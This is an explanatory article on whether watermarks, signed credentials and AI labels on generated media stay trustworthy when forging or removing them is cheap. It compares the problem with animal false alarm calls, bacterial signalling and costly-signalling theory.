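# Forged watermarks and labels: whether marks on AI-generated content stay believable when forging them is cheap

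## Provenance marks and the ways to cheat with them

Provenance marks are signals that accompany a picture, recording or text and show where it came from, or whether artificial intelligence (AI) made it. Google began adding one such mark to its AI output in 2023, and by late 2026 many of the largest AI companies were marking at least some of their tools' output. Once people rely on marks, some can gain by faking them. Biologists see the same problem in animals, which warn and court one another with signals that cheats can copy. When too many cheats do so, other animals may stop responding. Whether people likewise stop relying on provenance marks depends largely on how much effort or legal risk faking them involves.

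Suppose a picture appears online of a government minister taking an envelope of cash in a restaurant. If someone made it with ChatGPT, the file probably carried a signed record of its origin and an invisible pattern in the pixels when it left OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes both marks. The user could also have asked for a visible watermark, an option that an OpenAI help page explains. If a press photographer took the picture with a camera that signs its files, it might carry the same type of signed record, but naming the camera. The social network may have put "AI-generated" underneath the picture. Or the picture may carry no mark.

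### Watermarks, signed credentials and labels

A watermark here means a hidden pattern in the content itself that a matching detector can read. The most widely shared one is SynthID, from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that SynthID sits in the pixels of images and video and in the frequency components of sound, so it survives a screenshot or a re-save. It holds little information, roughly that a certain company's tool made or changed the file. Its ability to survive these changes doesn't show how well it resists being copied onto other content.

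A signed credential is a record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file with a digital signature that lets software check who issued the record. The usual standard is C2PA, named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and presented to users as Content Credentials. A credential can hold far more information than a watermark, such as which tool made the file and when, but it is easily lost. OpenAI lists uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the things that can remove it, which is why the company uses both a credential and a watermark on the same image.

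A label is a notice that people can read without a detector. Either the maker of the content or the platform that shows it can add one. A platform can base a label on a hidden watermark or credential, so a false watermark can lead the platform to add a false label unintentionally.

These carriers can bear two different messages. An AI mark means "AI made or edited this" and serves as a warning. A source mark means that the file came from a certain camera or newsroom, and it gives people a reason to trust the file. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* also separates signals that certify content as synthetic from those that certify it as "an authentic capture of real-world scenes". The same kind of carrier can bear either message. For example, a C2PA credential from ChatGPT is an AI mark, and one from a news camera is a source mark. In the summer of 2026, Apple was testing a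 source mark for the iPhone, a camera setting called Reference mode. Engadget's *Apple may introduce a photo authentication tool in iOS 27* described it as a possible counterpart to watermarks on AI images.

Neither message means that the content is true. A correctly signed photograph of a riot still misleads if someone posts it with the wrong city and year.

### The scale of marking in 2026

Google's own totals give the best idea of volume. In November 2025, *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) reported that more than 20 billion "pieces of content" had a SynthID watermark. By 19 May 2026, Google's count was over 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio, according to Rijo. By early October, the figures were 180 billion and 240,000 years, according to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*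 (Constantin, 2026). The November count may have used a different unit, so the jump from 20 to 100 billion is hard to interpret. The two later counts are comparable, and they imply roughly 570 million newly marked images and videos a day between those dates.

Other companies joined during the year. OpenAI had put signed credentials on its images since 2024, and on 19 May it announced that it would also add SynthID to them. It extended the watermark to audio on 31 July and began marking text in the European Union on 5 October. On 7 October, Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* that Google's detector, until then open only to selected testers, was available to everyone. According to WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026), published on 8 November, Apple's iOS 27.2 update for iPhones adds SynthID and C2PA marks to every picture from its Image Playground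 generator and to photographs that its AI tools have changed substantially.

Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, rather than Google's system, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, offers a detector for the output of its own apps. A European Broadcasting Union review of detection tools includes both (EBU, 2026). In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic commits to watermarking the text of new Claude models worldwide and signing the files they generate.

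| Company | Marks on its AI output | Where the public can check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID on images, video and audio; signed credentials on some images | SynthID Detector, Gemini, Search, Chrome | Constantin; Kohli and Richardson |
| OpenAI | SynthID and signed credentials on images; SynthID on audio; text marks in the EU | Its own page; SynthID Detector | OpenAI; Constantin |
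| Nvidia, Kakao | SynthID | SynthID Detector | Rijo |
| Apple | SynthID and signed credentials on generated images and larger edits | SynthID Detector; no checker in the Photos app | WinFuture |
| Meta | Content Seal | Its own page | EBU |
| ByteDance | Signed credentials and invisible watermarks | Its own preview page | EBU |
| Anthropic | Text watermarks and signed files, for models launched from 2 August 2026 | Anthropic has promised support for checking | Anthropic |

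Few people check for marks, relative to the number of marks. By Constantin's account, Google's checks in Search, Gemini and Chrome handle a little over a million requests a day, compared with those roughly 570 million new marked items, and many of the requests presumably concern files with no mark. Checking also takes some effort, because the public detector requires a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Simons (2026) notes in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that Gemini reads only the marks of Google's own tools, and OpenAI's page reads only those of OpenAI's. A watermark probably matters to most viewers only when a platform turns it into a label.

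### What a missing mark means

For now, a detector's failure to find a mark proves very little. Google's detector might find no mark in the picture of the minister because it is a photograph. The picture might also come from a generator that adds no mark, one whose mark this detector does not read, or a version that predates marking. Somebody may also have compressed it until the mark was too weak to detect. Google's portal displays the notice "This is not a general AI detector", which Rijo quotes, and OpenAI's tool likewise gives no verdict when it finds no mark.

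A little arithmetic shows how much depends on coverage. Let *p* be the share of pictures in some feed that are synthetic, and *m* the share of those synthetic pictures that carry a mark the detector can read. If no genuine photograph carries an AI mark, the chance that an unmarked picture is synthetic is

*p*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *pm*).

In an invented example, half the pictures in a feed are synthetic. If *m*, the share of synthetic pictures that carry a readable mark, is 60 per cent, a clean result lowers the chance that a picture is synthetic from 50 to about 29 per cent. If *m* is only 10 per cent, the chance falls to about 47 per cent, and the check is of little use. The companies' totals do not give the real *m*, because they count marked items and leave out what other generators produce without a mark. Among pictures made to deceive, *m* is surely lower than among AI pictures in general,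 since a deceiver can choose a generator that adds no mark.

The absence of a source mark is weaker evidence still. Most genuine photographs have none.

### Removal, false warnings and false badges

People can cheat with marks in three main ways, and each benefits and harms different people. One is removal, which takes off a true mark. The other two are kinds of forgery, which deliberately puts on a false mark.

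**Taking an AI mark off synthetic content.** Someone generates the picture of the minister and removes its AI mark so that viewers will take it for a photograph. The maker gains at the expense of the minister and the deceived viewers. States as well as pranksters have uses for convincing fakes. The Decoder mentions a doctored image of a protester that the White House shared, and AI-generated videos that Russian influence operations spread to discourage Ukrainians from enlisting. Removal can be easy. EBU found that SynthID detection failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image, and it cites a July 2026 Reuters analysis in which Meta's tool failed to detect some of Meta's own AI images after cropping. Internet users have also built tools that they say strip SynthID. Removal gives viewers no reason to doubt the AI marks they do find, but it makes the absence of a mark weaker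 evidence that content is authentic.

Someone can also cheat by putting an AI mark on a real photograph. Suppose a photograph incriminates a minister, and the minister's friends mark it as AI-generated so that the public will dismiss it. The minister benefits, the photographer and the newspaper lose their credibility, and the public loses evidence of a crime. The false mark also harms other people later if it is exposed, because viewers then have more reason to ignore the next true one.

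A crude version of this trick needs no forged pattern. Apple's software marks a photograph when the user extends its edges with AI, and Google's detector does not distinguish a wholly generated picture from an edited photograph, as WinFuture points out. Someone could add a strip of invented tablecloth to the genuine picture, circulate that copy and invite people to check it. The mark would be accurate, since AI did edit the file, but many viewers would still conclude that the bribe never happened. The technology press sometimes reads the mark that way too. Simons writes that a SynthID watermark "almost guarantees that a media file was generated by AI". Marks can also mislead when nobody intends to deceive. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, observes that Claude's watermark also appears on human writing that the model only proofread, while a publisher may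 run an article written entirely by AI without a label.

**Putting a source mark on a fake.** Someone generates the bribery scene and gives it a credential that appears to come from a news agency's camera. This helps the forger more than removing a mark could, because the credential gives people a reason to believe the picture. The minister and the viewers are harmed again, and so is the agency, because its name is on the fake. Honest photographers who sign their work are also harmed if editors start to doubt signatures in general.

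*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft study of provenance records, watermarks and related techniques, uses the term "reversal" for attacks that make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real, which covers both kinds of forgery. People can also remove the source mark from a genuine photograph simply by taking a screenshot, but that only produces another unmarked picture.

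The forgery cost is everything a forger expects to spend or lose on one false mark, including money, skill, time and likely penalties. For the tablecloth trick, it is close to zero apart from any penalty.

### Marks as signals

In the biology of communication, a sender gives a signal, and a receiver perceives it and decides how to act. A signal is honest when it is true often enough that receivers do better, on average, by acting on it than by ignoring it. An honest signal can therefore include some lies. In signal collapse, receivers ignore the signal and honest senders no longer gain by giving it.

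An AI mark resembles an alarm call. A bird that spots a hawk calls out, and its neighbours drop their food and take cover. A false call makes them lose feeding time, and the caller can take the food they abandon. Similarly, a viewer who trusts an AI mark stops believing the picture, so a forger can benefit from putting the mark on a true picture. A source mark is more like a badge of quality, such as bright plumage that only a well-fed bird can grow. Rivals and possible mates treat the bird better because of its plumage, much as an editor treats a signed photograph better than an anonymous one, so a cheat would want the badge without the quality.

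The theory of signals fits source marks better than AI marks. A newsroom decides whether to sign its pictures, and an iPhone owner would have had to switch on Reference mode. If signing stopped earning trust, they could stop doing it, and the badge would disappear much as the theory describes. With an AI mark, the company that runs the generator usually applies the warning, and the person who posts the picture may not know it is there or may want it removed. The company's reward for honest marking has little to do with how any one viewer responds. OpenAI extended its marks to text to comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic names its legal obligations among its reasons for marking. AI marks could therefore keep appearing by the billion after viewers had begun to ignore them, so detecting the change would require evidence of how viewers behave, not a count of marked files.

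## False alarms in animals and when listeners stop responding

Biologists have studied cheating most closely in alarm calls, partly because false alarms are comparatively easy to spot. An animal calls and its neighbours run, but no predator appears. Biologists have reported false alarms in squirrels, swallows, great tits, antelopes and several monkeys, usually in contests over food or mates. Some listeners tolerate the cheating and keep responding. Others discount one particular call, or any call in a situation where cheating is common, and some trust only callers they know. Listeners could also ignore the signal altogether, which would be signal collapse.

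### Drongos that steal food with false alarms

The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, catches insects and also steals food from other animals. In the Kalahari Desert it follows meerkats and groups of pied babblers, which are ground-feeding birds. When a drongo sees a predator, it gives an alarm call, and the animals below run for cover. Sometimes it gives the alarm when there is no predator, just after a babbler has found something large to eat. The babbler drops the food and runs, and the drongo flies down to take it.

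The zoologist Tom Flower spent eleven months following about 50 drongos, which he identified by their coloured rings. National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk* reports the main results of his 2011 study. About half of the drongos' thefts involved a false alarm, and the birds gave roughly three false alarms for every true one. Flower also played recordings of true and false alarms to babblers and meerkats, which were equally likely to abandon their food for either. They did not run from the drongo's other calls.

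The later study *Deception by flexible alarm mimicry in an African bird* (Flower, Gribble and Ridley, 2014) put stolen food at 23 per cent of the drongos' intake by weight. If thefts with and without a false alarm brought in equal amounts, false alarms would supply about 12 per cent of a drongo's food. The real share may be lower, because drongos used false alarms partly for small items that were not worth a physical attack, according to Flower's doctoral thesis, *Food theft by deceptive alarm calls in the fork-tailed drongo*.

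About three-quarters of the alarms were false, yet the victims still ran. The usual explanation is that a babbler loses only a meal by running from a false alarm but may lose its life by ignoring a true one. The victims also spend less time watching for predators and find more food when the drongo is nearby. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* (2023), a modelling study, describes the babblers' position as a trade in which they gain protection from the true alarms but must put up with the false ones.

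But their tolerance has limits. Flower, Gribble and Ridley gave each of 22 babblers some food, played it an alarm, and timed how long it took to go back to eating. Each bird heard three alarms, 20 minutes apart. In some trials all three were the same call, either the drongo's own alarm or its imitation of a starling's. In the others, the third call was of the other type. After the third alarm, the babblers went back to eating sooner if the call had stayed the same, but took as long as before if it had changed, whichever of the two calls came last.

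Drongos can take advantage of this because each bird uses many different alarm calls, 17 on average. Of the 51 types that the researchers recorded in false alarms, 45 imitated other species. In the 151 cases where they saw a drongo try to rob the same victim again, it changed its call about three-quarters of the time, and was more likely to do so if the last attempt had failed. After a failure, drongos that changed the call were also more likely to get the food than those that repeated it.

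The babblers trusted some calls less from the start. National Geographic reports that they "largely ignore" false versions of the drongo's own alarm, but the 2014 study suggests they discount it less than that. In a separate test on 20 babblers, the birds went back to their food sooner after the drongo's own alarm than after its imitation of a starling or a babbler, but they still reacted to the drongo's own alarm for longer than to a harmless territorial call.

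These birds therefore discounted a particular call but still responded to alarms in general. They heard only three calls, 20 minutes apart, so the evidence doesn't show what happens over months. Flower, Gribble and Ridley suggest that victims may eventually learn to ignore a drongo's whole repertoire or to recognise the individual thief. A forger of provenance marks could try the same tactic, moving to another company's watermark or another kind of label once people stopped believing the first. That would work only if people judged each mark separately, as the babblers seem to judge calls.

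### Monkeys that call over food

Drongos mostly deceive other species. Monkeys give false alarms to members of their own group, which should be harder to keep up because the same animals hear the caller every day. In *Monkeys crying wolf?*, the primatologist Brandon Wheeler (2009) describes looking for such calls among tufted capuchins in Iguazú National Park, Argentina. He put pieces of banana on wooden platforms hung from trees. A high-ranking capuchin can keep others off a platform, so a low-ranking one has a motive to scare it away. Wheeler studied the "hiccup", a call capuchins give when they see a wild cat or a snake.

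Because an observer on the forest floor can miss a snake, Wheeler counted a call as deceptive only if the monkey gave at least two hiccups in quick succession, showed no other sign of having seen a threat, had not just been attacked by another monkey, and was not repeating another monkey's alarm. Observers watched one monkey at a time, for 499 observation periods. Deceptive alarms occurred in 25 of them, and hiccups at a possible threat in four. Low-ranking monkeys gave 24 of the 25 deceptive alarms. At least one neighbour fled in ten cases, and in seven of those the caller probably got more to eat as a result.

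The other fifteen calls did not make any monkey flee, and a second study shows why a caller could not count on success. *Decrease in alarm call response among tufted capuchins in competitive feeding contexts* (Wheeler, 2010) compared how monkeys reacted to hiccups at the platforms and elsewhere in the forest, again leaving out calls with an identifiable cause.

| Reaction of the monkey under observation | Away from contested food (44 alarms) | At the platforms (105 alarms) |
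|---|---|---|
| Fled | 27.3% | 7.6% |
| Looked around without fleeing | 25.0% | 21.9% |
| Did nothing | 47.7% | 70.5% |

The 7.6 per cent figure is lower than the 10 in 25 from the first study mainly because the measures differ. In the first study, a call counted as successful if any monkey within ten metres fled, while in the second, Wheeler recorded what one particular monkey did.

The capuchins fled less often but kept looking around. Fleeing means giving up the bananas, while looking around takes only a moment and lets the monkey stay where it is. One of Wheeler's predictions failed. He expected monkeys on or beside a platform to ignore alarms most, since they had the most to lose by running. Those on a platform rarely fled (two times in 30), but those just beside one fled in four of 17 cases, more often than monkeys farther away. The numbers are so small that this result is hard to interpret.

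The monkeys might have been hearing some difference between true and false hiccups. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012) tested this in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*. They measured 28 acoustic features in recordings from 163 bouts of calling and tried to sort the calls by cause: a predator, an attack by another monkey, or nothing visible. They sorted 44 per cent correctly, against 33 per cent for guessing, and that small advantage disappeared once they allowed for differences between individual voices. They also played recordings to monkeys that were not competing for food, which reacted to 10 of 12 true alarms and 11 of 12 false ones.

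A false hiccup is therefore convincing when there are no bananas around, so the situation seems to account for the monkeys' indifference at the platforms. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt note that a capuchin at a platform may believe the alarm less, or may believe it just as much but be unwilling to leave the food. They propose a test using the capuchins' "bark", which warns of birds of prey and doesn't seem to be used deceptively. If monkeys also ignored barks while feeding, the explanation would probably be the food rather than distrust. Similarly, someone who shares a picture with an AI label may doubt the label, or may believe it and not care.

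For *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023) set up ten cameras where people regularly fed a wild band of the monkeys in central China. They recorded 200 feeding sessions and analysed 7,772 alarm calls. Another alarm had set off 3,494 of the calls, an attack by another monkey had set off 142, and a possible threat had set off 221. They classed the remaining 3,915, about half, as deceptive, which is nearly 18 for each call set off by a possible threat.

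Wang and colleagues found that the monkeys were more likely to respond to alarms in winter, in bad weather and at the start of a feeding session. If they discounted alarms as capuchins do, they should have responded least at these times, when competition for food was fiercest. They also did not respond significantly less to females, although females gave deceptive alarms more often than males. The only hint of discounting was that other monkeys were more likely to flee after an alarm the longer it had been since the last deceptive one, which resembles the babblers' fading reaction.

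It is doubtful that this shows monkeys tolerating a large number of false alarms. The study counted calling back as a response, as well as fleeing, so some of the extra responses in winter may be other hungry monkeys making alarms of their own. Nobody played recordings to the monkeys to test what the call means to them, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be a general alert or a sign of distress. If so, many of the 3,915 calls would not be lies, and listeners would have no reason to stop responding.

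### Siberian jays and callers they know

A listener can also consider who is calling. Siberian jays live in family groups of a breeding pair and up to five other birds. Each group defends a territory where its members hide food for the winter. The jays have a special call for a perched hawk. Neighbours that sneak onto a territory sometimes give this call when there is no hawk, to get at the food.

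In *Who do you trust?*, Cunha and Griesser (2021) played jays' hawk alarm calls to breeding jays in northern Sweden while each bird fed alone on pig fat. In the first experiment, 12 jays heard a former group member they had lived apart from for two to five years and, on another day, a stranger from at least six kilometres away. In the second, the jays heard a current neighbour and a stranger. The researchers timed how soon each bird left the food and how long it stayed away.

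| Call that the jay heard | Average time before leaving | Average time before returning |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary feeding) | 45.1 seconds | 68.0 seconds |
| Former group member | 0.3 seconds | 437.2 seconds |
| Stranger, first experiment | 9.2 seconds | 183.6 seconds |
| Neighbour | 20.1 seconds | 193.0 seconds |
| Stranger, second experiment | 15.2 seconds | 131.7 seconds |

When the jays heard a former companion's voice, they left at once and stayed away for about seven minutes. They responded alike to neighbours and strangers, mostly carrying on eating for a while. Familiarity can't explain the difference, because jays meet their neighbours about once a day. They still left sooner than during ordinary feeding, so they didn't ignore outsiders completely. Among former companions, neither kinship nor how long they had lived together made a detectable difference, though with 12 birds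 only a large effect would have shown up.

Cunha and Griesser report that jays gave a false hawk call about once every five days but met a perched hawk only about once every eight and a half months, or roughly 50 false calls for each hawk. At that rate, a jay loses little by reacting slowly to a neighbour's call.

An earlier experiment may explain why neighbours still bother to call. Breeders that were feeding with young birds left at once when they heard a stranger's hawk call. Cunha and Griesser suggest that parents respond to every alarm in front of their young so that the young learn what the call means. If so, cheating neighbours would still get a response for part of the year.

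The jays' method depends on telling voices apart. They may remember individual birds, or they may respond to any call that sounds like their own group's, since former companions' calls were more alike than those of other jays. If they respond to the group's sound, a cheat could fool them by imitating it. Drongos do something similar when they mimic the alarm calls of starlings, which babblers heed more than the drongos' own. A source mark is meant to let people judge a picture by its sender, as jays judge a call, so it is useful only if outsiders cannot easily copy the sender's signature.

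### Bacteria that evolved to signal less

None of these animals stopped using its alarm call. The clearest breakdown of a signal comes from the laboratory, in the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Its cells release small signal molecules that build up as the population grows. When there are enough of them, the cells release more signal and make enzymes that break down protein outside the cell into food. Biologists call this quorum sensing. Making the enzymes takes energy, but any cell nearby can eat the food. A cell can therefore cheat by signalling less, by ignoring the signal, or by signalling so strongly that other cells make more of the enzymes.

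Popat, Pollitt and colleagues (2015), in *Conflict of interest and signal interference*, let these bacteria evolve for 20 rounds of growth, about 120 generations, in a liquid where full growth required the enzymes. They set up four treatments with five separate populations in each. In every round they divided each population among ten tubes, let it grow for a day, mixed the tubes and picked new founders from the mixture. Tubes where the bacteria had grown well contributed more cells, and so more founders for the next round.

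The treatments differed mainly in how many founders shared a tube. With one founder, all the cells were nearly identical, which the researchers called high relatedness. A cheat grew only among its own descendants, so the tube did badly and few of its descendants reached the next round. With ten founders, a cheat could live off the enzymes that others made. A third treatment had two founders per tube. The fourth also had one founder per tube, but the researchers added an artificial version of the signal, so its concentration no longer indicated how many cells were present.

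After the last round, Popat and colleagues measured how well each population grew, how much enzyme it released, and how active its main signalling gene was, which they tracked by linking it to a gene that makes cells glow. In populations with ten founders per tube, all three measures had fallen below the level of the original strain. With two founders there was no significant change, and with one founder all three had risen. Bacteria from the ten-founder tubes also reacted less when the researchers added signal.

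In this study, "breakdown" meant that the ten-founder populations signalled and responded less, on average, than their ancestor and populations in the other treatments, though signalling had not disappeared. Signalling also varied more within the ten-founder populations than within the others, as it would if cheats were living beside cells that still signalled normally. Genome sequencing suggested that the decline could arise in several ways. Mutations in three genes known to affect quorum sensing appeared in the ten-founder treatment, each in a different population, and in neither of the other relatedness treatments.

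These cheats saved effort by making less signal and less enzyme. Unlike drongos, they did not spread false information. Earlier theory had predicted that moderate relatedness would favour cells that signalled strongly but responded weakly, manipulating others into doing the work. Popat and colleagues showed in a separate test that extra signal did help a cheating strain when it grew alongside normal cells, but no such manipulators evolved in their populations. One possible reason they give is that, in this species, a cell that responds less to the signal also makes less of it.

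The treatment with artificial signal comes closer to forgery because it made the signal unreliable. The bacteria evolved to produce less signal themselves. They grew better than populations without that history when the artificial signal was present and worse when it was absent, which suggests that they had adjusted to a constant false background. However, their output of the enzymes that the signal controls did not differ measurably from that of the comparison populations. With AI marks the reverse could happen, and marking could continue after viewers had stopped responding.

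### How often animals abandon a signal

In none of the four field cases did listeners abandon the signal. Nor does the amount of cheating, by itself, predict how they reacted.

| Listeners | Amount of cheating | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Babblers and meerkats | About 3 false drongo alarms for each true one | Tolerated most alarms; babblers discounted a repeated call |
| Capuchins | 25 deceptive alarms and 4 at possible threats, while feeding | Fled less often near contested food |
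| Snub-nosed monkeys | About 18 apparently deceptive alarms for each one at a possible threat, while feeding | Kept responding |
| Siberian jays | About 50 false calls for each hawk | Fled at once only from the calls of former group members |

The ratios are only roughly comparable. Both monkey studies took place where people had put out food, which brings the animals together and gives them more to compete over, so the studies probably overstate how common false alarms are the rest of the time. Even so, listeners can go on responding when most of the alarms they hear are false.

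In this literature, the collapse of listeners' responses is mainly a prediction. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt write in their introduction that natural selection should produce it when a signal becomes too unreliable. They cite theoretical work and general books on animal signals, but their own capuchins still responded to false alarms. Flower, Gribble and Ridley also open with the general statement that victims "ultimately ignore deceptive signals when they are produced too frequently", but in their experiment a change of call was enough to restore the response. The bacteria changed in the predicted direction in every treatment where theory expected a decline, but only partially.

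Field studies are poorly suited to finding a collapse, though, because biologists choose signals that animals still use. If a species stopped responding to a call thousands of years ago and then stopped giving it, there would be no call to record. Evolution also takes many generations, whereas most of these experiments lasted minutes or days for each animal. Popat and colleagues could watch a signal decline because bacteria reproduce quickly. The lack of observed collapses in the wild is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

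Alarm calls are also unusually likely to survive cheating, because ignoring a true one can be fatal. Listeners therefore have a strong reason to tolerate many false calls before they reach the trust threshold, the share of false signals above which they would do better to ignore them all. Someone who ignores a true AI mark usually risks only believing that a fake picture is real. People can also change their habits within days, without waiting for natural selection, so viewers may stop trusting a mark much sooner than babblers stop responding to a drongo's alarm calls.

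## Which costs keep a signal honest

Few signals are as dangerous to ignore as an alarm call. When other signals stay honest, it is usually because cheating harms the sender in some way. Biologists have argued for fifty years about what that harm has to be. The first popular answer, that honest signals must be a burden to produce, turned out to be far too general. It would imply that nobody should trust a mark that is easy to make.

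### The handicap principle

In 1975 the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's train is believable because it is a burden. A weak male could not survive with a large train, so a female who sees one can conclude that its owner is strong. Zahavi called such signals handicaps and later extended the idea, as the handicap principle, to all animal communication. He argued that reliable signals have to be wasteful because only an animal with plenty to spare can waste any of it. Critics pointed out that a female who chose a male with a handicap would have sons who inherited it.

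The principle became widely accepted after *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) gave it a mathematical form. In this model, each male has a quality that females cannot see, and he chooses how much to advertise. Females infer his quality from his advertising and treat him accordingly. Grafen assumed that advertising lowers a male's fitness if the females' opinion of him stays the same, and that a better opinion raises it. Crucially, he also assumed that a little more advertising, relative to the benefit of a better opinion, lowers a good male's fitness less than a bad male's.

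In Grafen's worked example, a male of quality *q* who advertises at level *a*, which is at least 1, survives with probability *q* to the power *a*. If a male with a quality of 0.8 raises his advertising from 1 to 2, his chance of survival falls by a fifth, from 80 to 64 per cent. For a male with a quality of 0.2, the same increase cuts it by four-fifths, from 20 to 4 per cent. With these survival chances, the model has an equilibrium, a state in which no sender or receiver would gain by changing its behaviour alone. There, better males advertise more, and females judge every male's quality correctly.

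Grafen also argued the converse, that any trait which signals quality "must be a handicap". If a male does best at his current level of advertising, even though advertising slightly more would improve the females' opinion of him, then the extra advertising must cost him at least as much as he would gain from it. This is true, but it doesn't show how much his current level of advertising costs him.

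### Honest signals that cost nothing

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that an honest signaler might incur no cost. In their simplest example, an animal can signal any quality up to its true one at no cost, but dies if it signals a higher one. Every animal then signals its true quality and incurs no cost. The example is deliberately absurd, but they proved that smooth cost curves can have nearly the same effect if the cost rises steeply enough just beyond the honest level. Honest signaling was costly for the males in Grafen's model because of the particular cost formula it used.

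The condition is easiest to state for a signal that a sender either gives or doesn't give, like most provenance marks. Let *g* be what an honest sender gains by giving the signal, and *c* what it costs that sender, both compared with staying silent. Let *G* and *C* be the same amounts for a cheat. The signal separates honest senders from cheats if

*c* < *g* and *C* > *G*.

The first half makes signalling worthwhile for honest senders, and the second leaves cheats worse off if they signal. Neither half requires *c* to be above zero, and it can be negative when a sender would enjoy giving the signal anyway. A child who tells her parents about a good grade gives up nothing by doing so, and they can still believe her if a lie would get her into trouble.

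Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, worked out the full range of possible costs for signals that vary in strength. Suppose a sender uses its signal to ask for an amount *z* of something, such as food, and the receiver does best to give an amount *h*. In the simpler version of their model, where costs and benefits add up, the sender's payoff near the honest point comes to

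*V* + *D* − *ε*(*z* − *h*)².

Here *V* is the value of receiving *h*, and *D* is the honest signal's cost to the sender if negative, or its benefit if positive. The last term, with *ε* greater than zero, is a loss that grows as the sender asks for more or less than *h*. Changing *D* raises or lowers the sender's payoff by the same amount for every request, so the sender still does best by honestly asking for *h*. Számadó and colleagues found that honest signals can also cost nothing or benefit the sender when costs and benefits are multiplied together, as survival and mating success are in Grafen's model. Earlier models had ruled this out by assuming that stronger signals always cost more, and that the worst senders give no signal and bear no cost.

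These results show that an honest equilibrium can exist, but animals or people may never reach it. Számadó and colleagues acknowledge that a population could instead settle into a partly dishonest state.

### The defence of costly signals

In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) argue that biologists should abandon the handicap principle. They say that decades of research have produced no clear evidence for it, and that even the peacock's train does not seem to hinder the bird's movement. They prefer to explain honesty by "trade-offs" between what a sender gives up to signal and what it gets in return.

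In *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues defend the handicap *hypothesis* but agree that the handicap *principle*, which covers all honest signals, is false. The hypothesis is that some signals are honest because they cost weaker senders more, and that honest senders bear a substantial cost. Field research has to determine which signals work this way. Bergstrom was also one of the three scientists behind the 2001 correction, so the two camps overlap.

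Chisausky and colleagues add that cheats need not face higher costs than honest senders. A hungry nestling is weak, so begging may tire it more than it tires a well-fed one. Its begging can still be honest because food is worth much more to it. In the symbols above, *C* can be smaller than *c* as long as *G* is smaller than *C*.

Grafen's later work also accepts that honest signals can impose little handicap. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) starts from a trait that differs between good and bad males before it becomes a signal, such as a tail that is useful in flight. If the best tail length for flying rises steeply with quality, a poor male needs a badly unsuitable tail to pass for a good one, and good males hardly have to exaggerate theirs. If it rises only slightly, faking does a poor male little harm, and good males must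 grow much longer tails to stand out. A large handicap in honest signals can therefore result from faking being easy. With the model's other settings at 1, halving the slope doubles the limit that the exaggeration approaches.

Biernaskie and colleagues note that this escape fails if lower-quality males can still manage to fake the strongest possible signal, because the best males then cannot distinguish themselves and the honest equilibrium breaks down. A signed credential has no stronger form, because it is either valid or invalid, so a newsroom whose signature has become easy to forge cannot set itself apart this way.

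### An experiment with 196 students

Researchers can easily change the cost of a signal in a game, which is difficult to do with animals. For *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) recruited 196 students at Corvinus University of Budapest. In each round, a computer made half of them senders and half receivers, and made half of the senders "high-quality". The students saw neutral colours instead of these labels. A sender chose one of two symbols, and a receiver who saw the symbol but not the sender's type decided whether to hand over a prize.

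Every sender wanted the prize, worth 1,200 forints (about four euros). A receiver earned the same amount for giving it to a high-quality sender or withholding it from a low-quality one. Afterwards the players learned the sender's type, and the computer assigned new roles. Each group played three of the nine treatments for 20 rounds apiece, and every student received the earnings from one randomly chosen round.

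The researchers varied the prices of the two symbols, which they called the low-intensity and high-intensity signals. The columns of the table below show how much more the high signal cost than the low one. The rows show whether a high-quality sender earned 100 forints, paid nothing or paid 100 forints for using the high signal. The nine cells in the middle show what that sender earned or paid for using the low signal. Low-quality senders always got the low signal for free. A choice counted as honest if a high-quality sender used the high signal or a low-quality sender used the low one.

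| High-quality sender's price for the high signal | No extra cost for either type | 1,500 extra for both types | 1,500 extra for low-quality senders, 200 for high-quality | Honest choices in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned 100 | Earned 100 | Earned 1,600 | Earned 300 | 59.4% |
| Free | Free | Earned 1,500 | Earned 200 | 57.0% |
| Paid 100 | Paid 100 | Earned 1,400 | Earned 100 | 60.3% |
| **Honest choices in the column** | 49.1% | 55.9% | 71.0% | |

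The handicap principle predicts honest signals in the treatments where high-quality senders paid for the high signal. The newer theory predicts them where that signal cost low-quality senders more than the prize was worth. Honesty varied far more than chance would explain with the cost to low-quality senders, but not with the cost to high-quality senders. It was highest in the treatment that paid high-quality senders to use the high signal and charged low-quality senders 1,500 forints for it.

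Receivers responded to the difference, following the signal in 66 per cent of their decisions in the right-hand column, compared with about 50 and 51 per cent in the other two. They did better than chance only in the right-hand column, where they made the right decision 58 per cent of the time.

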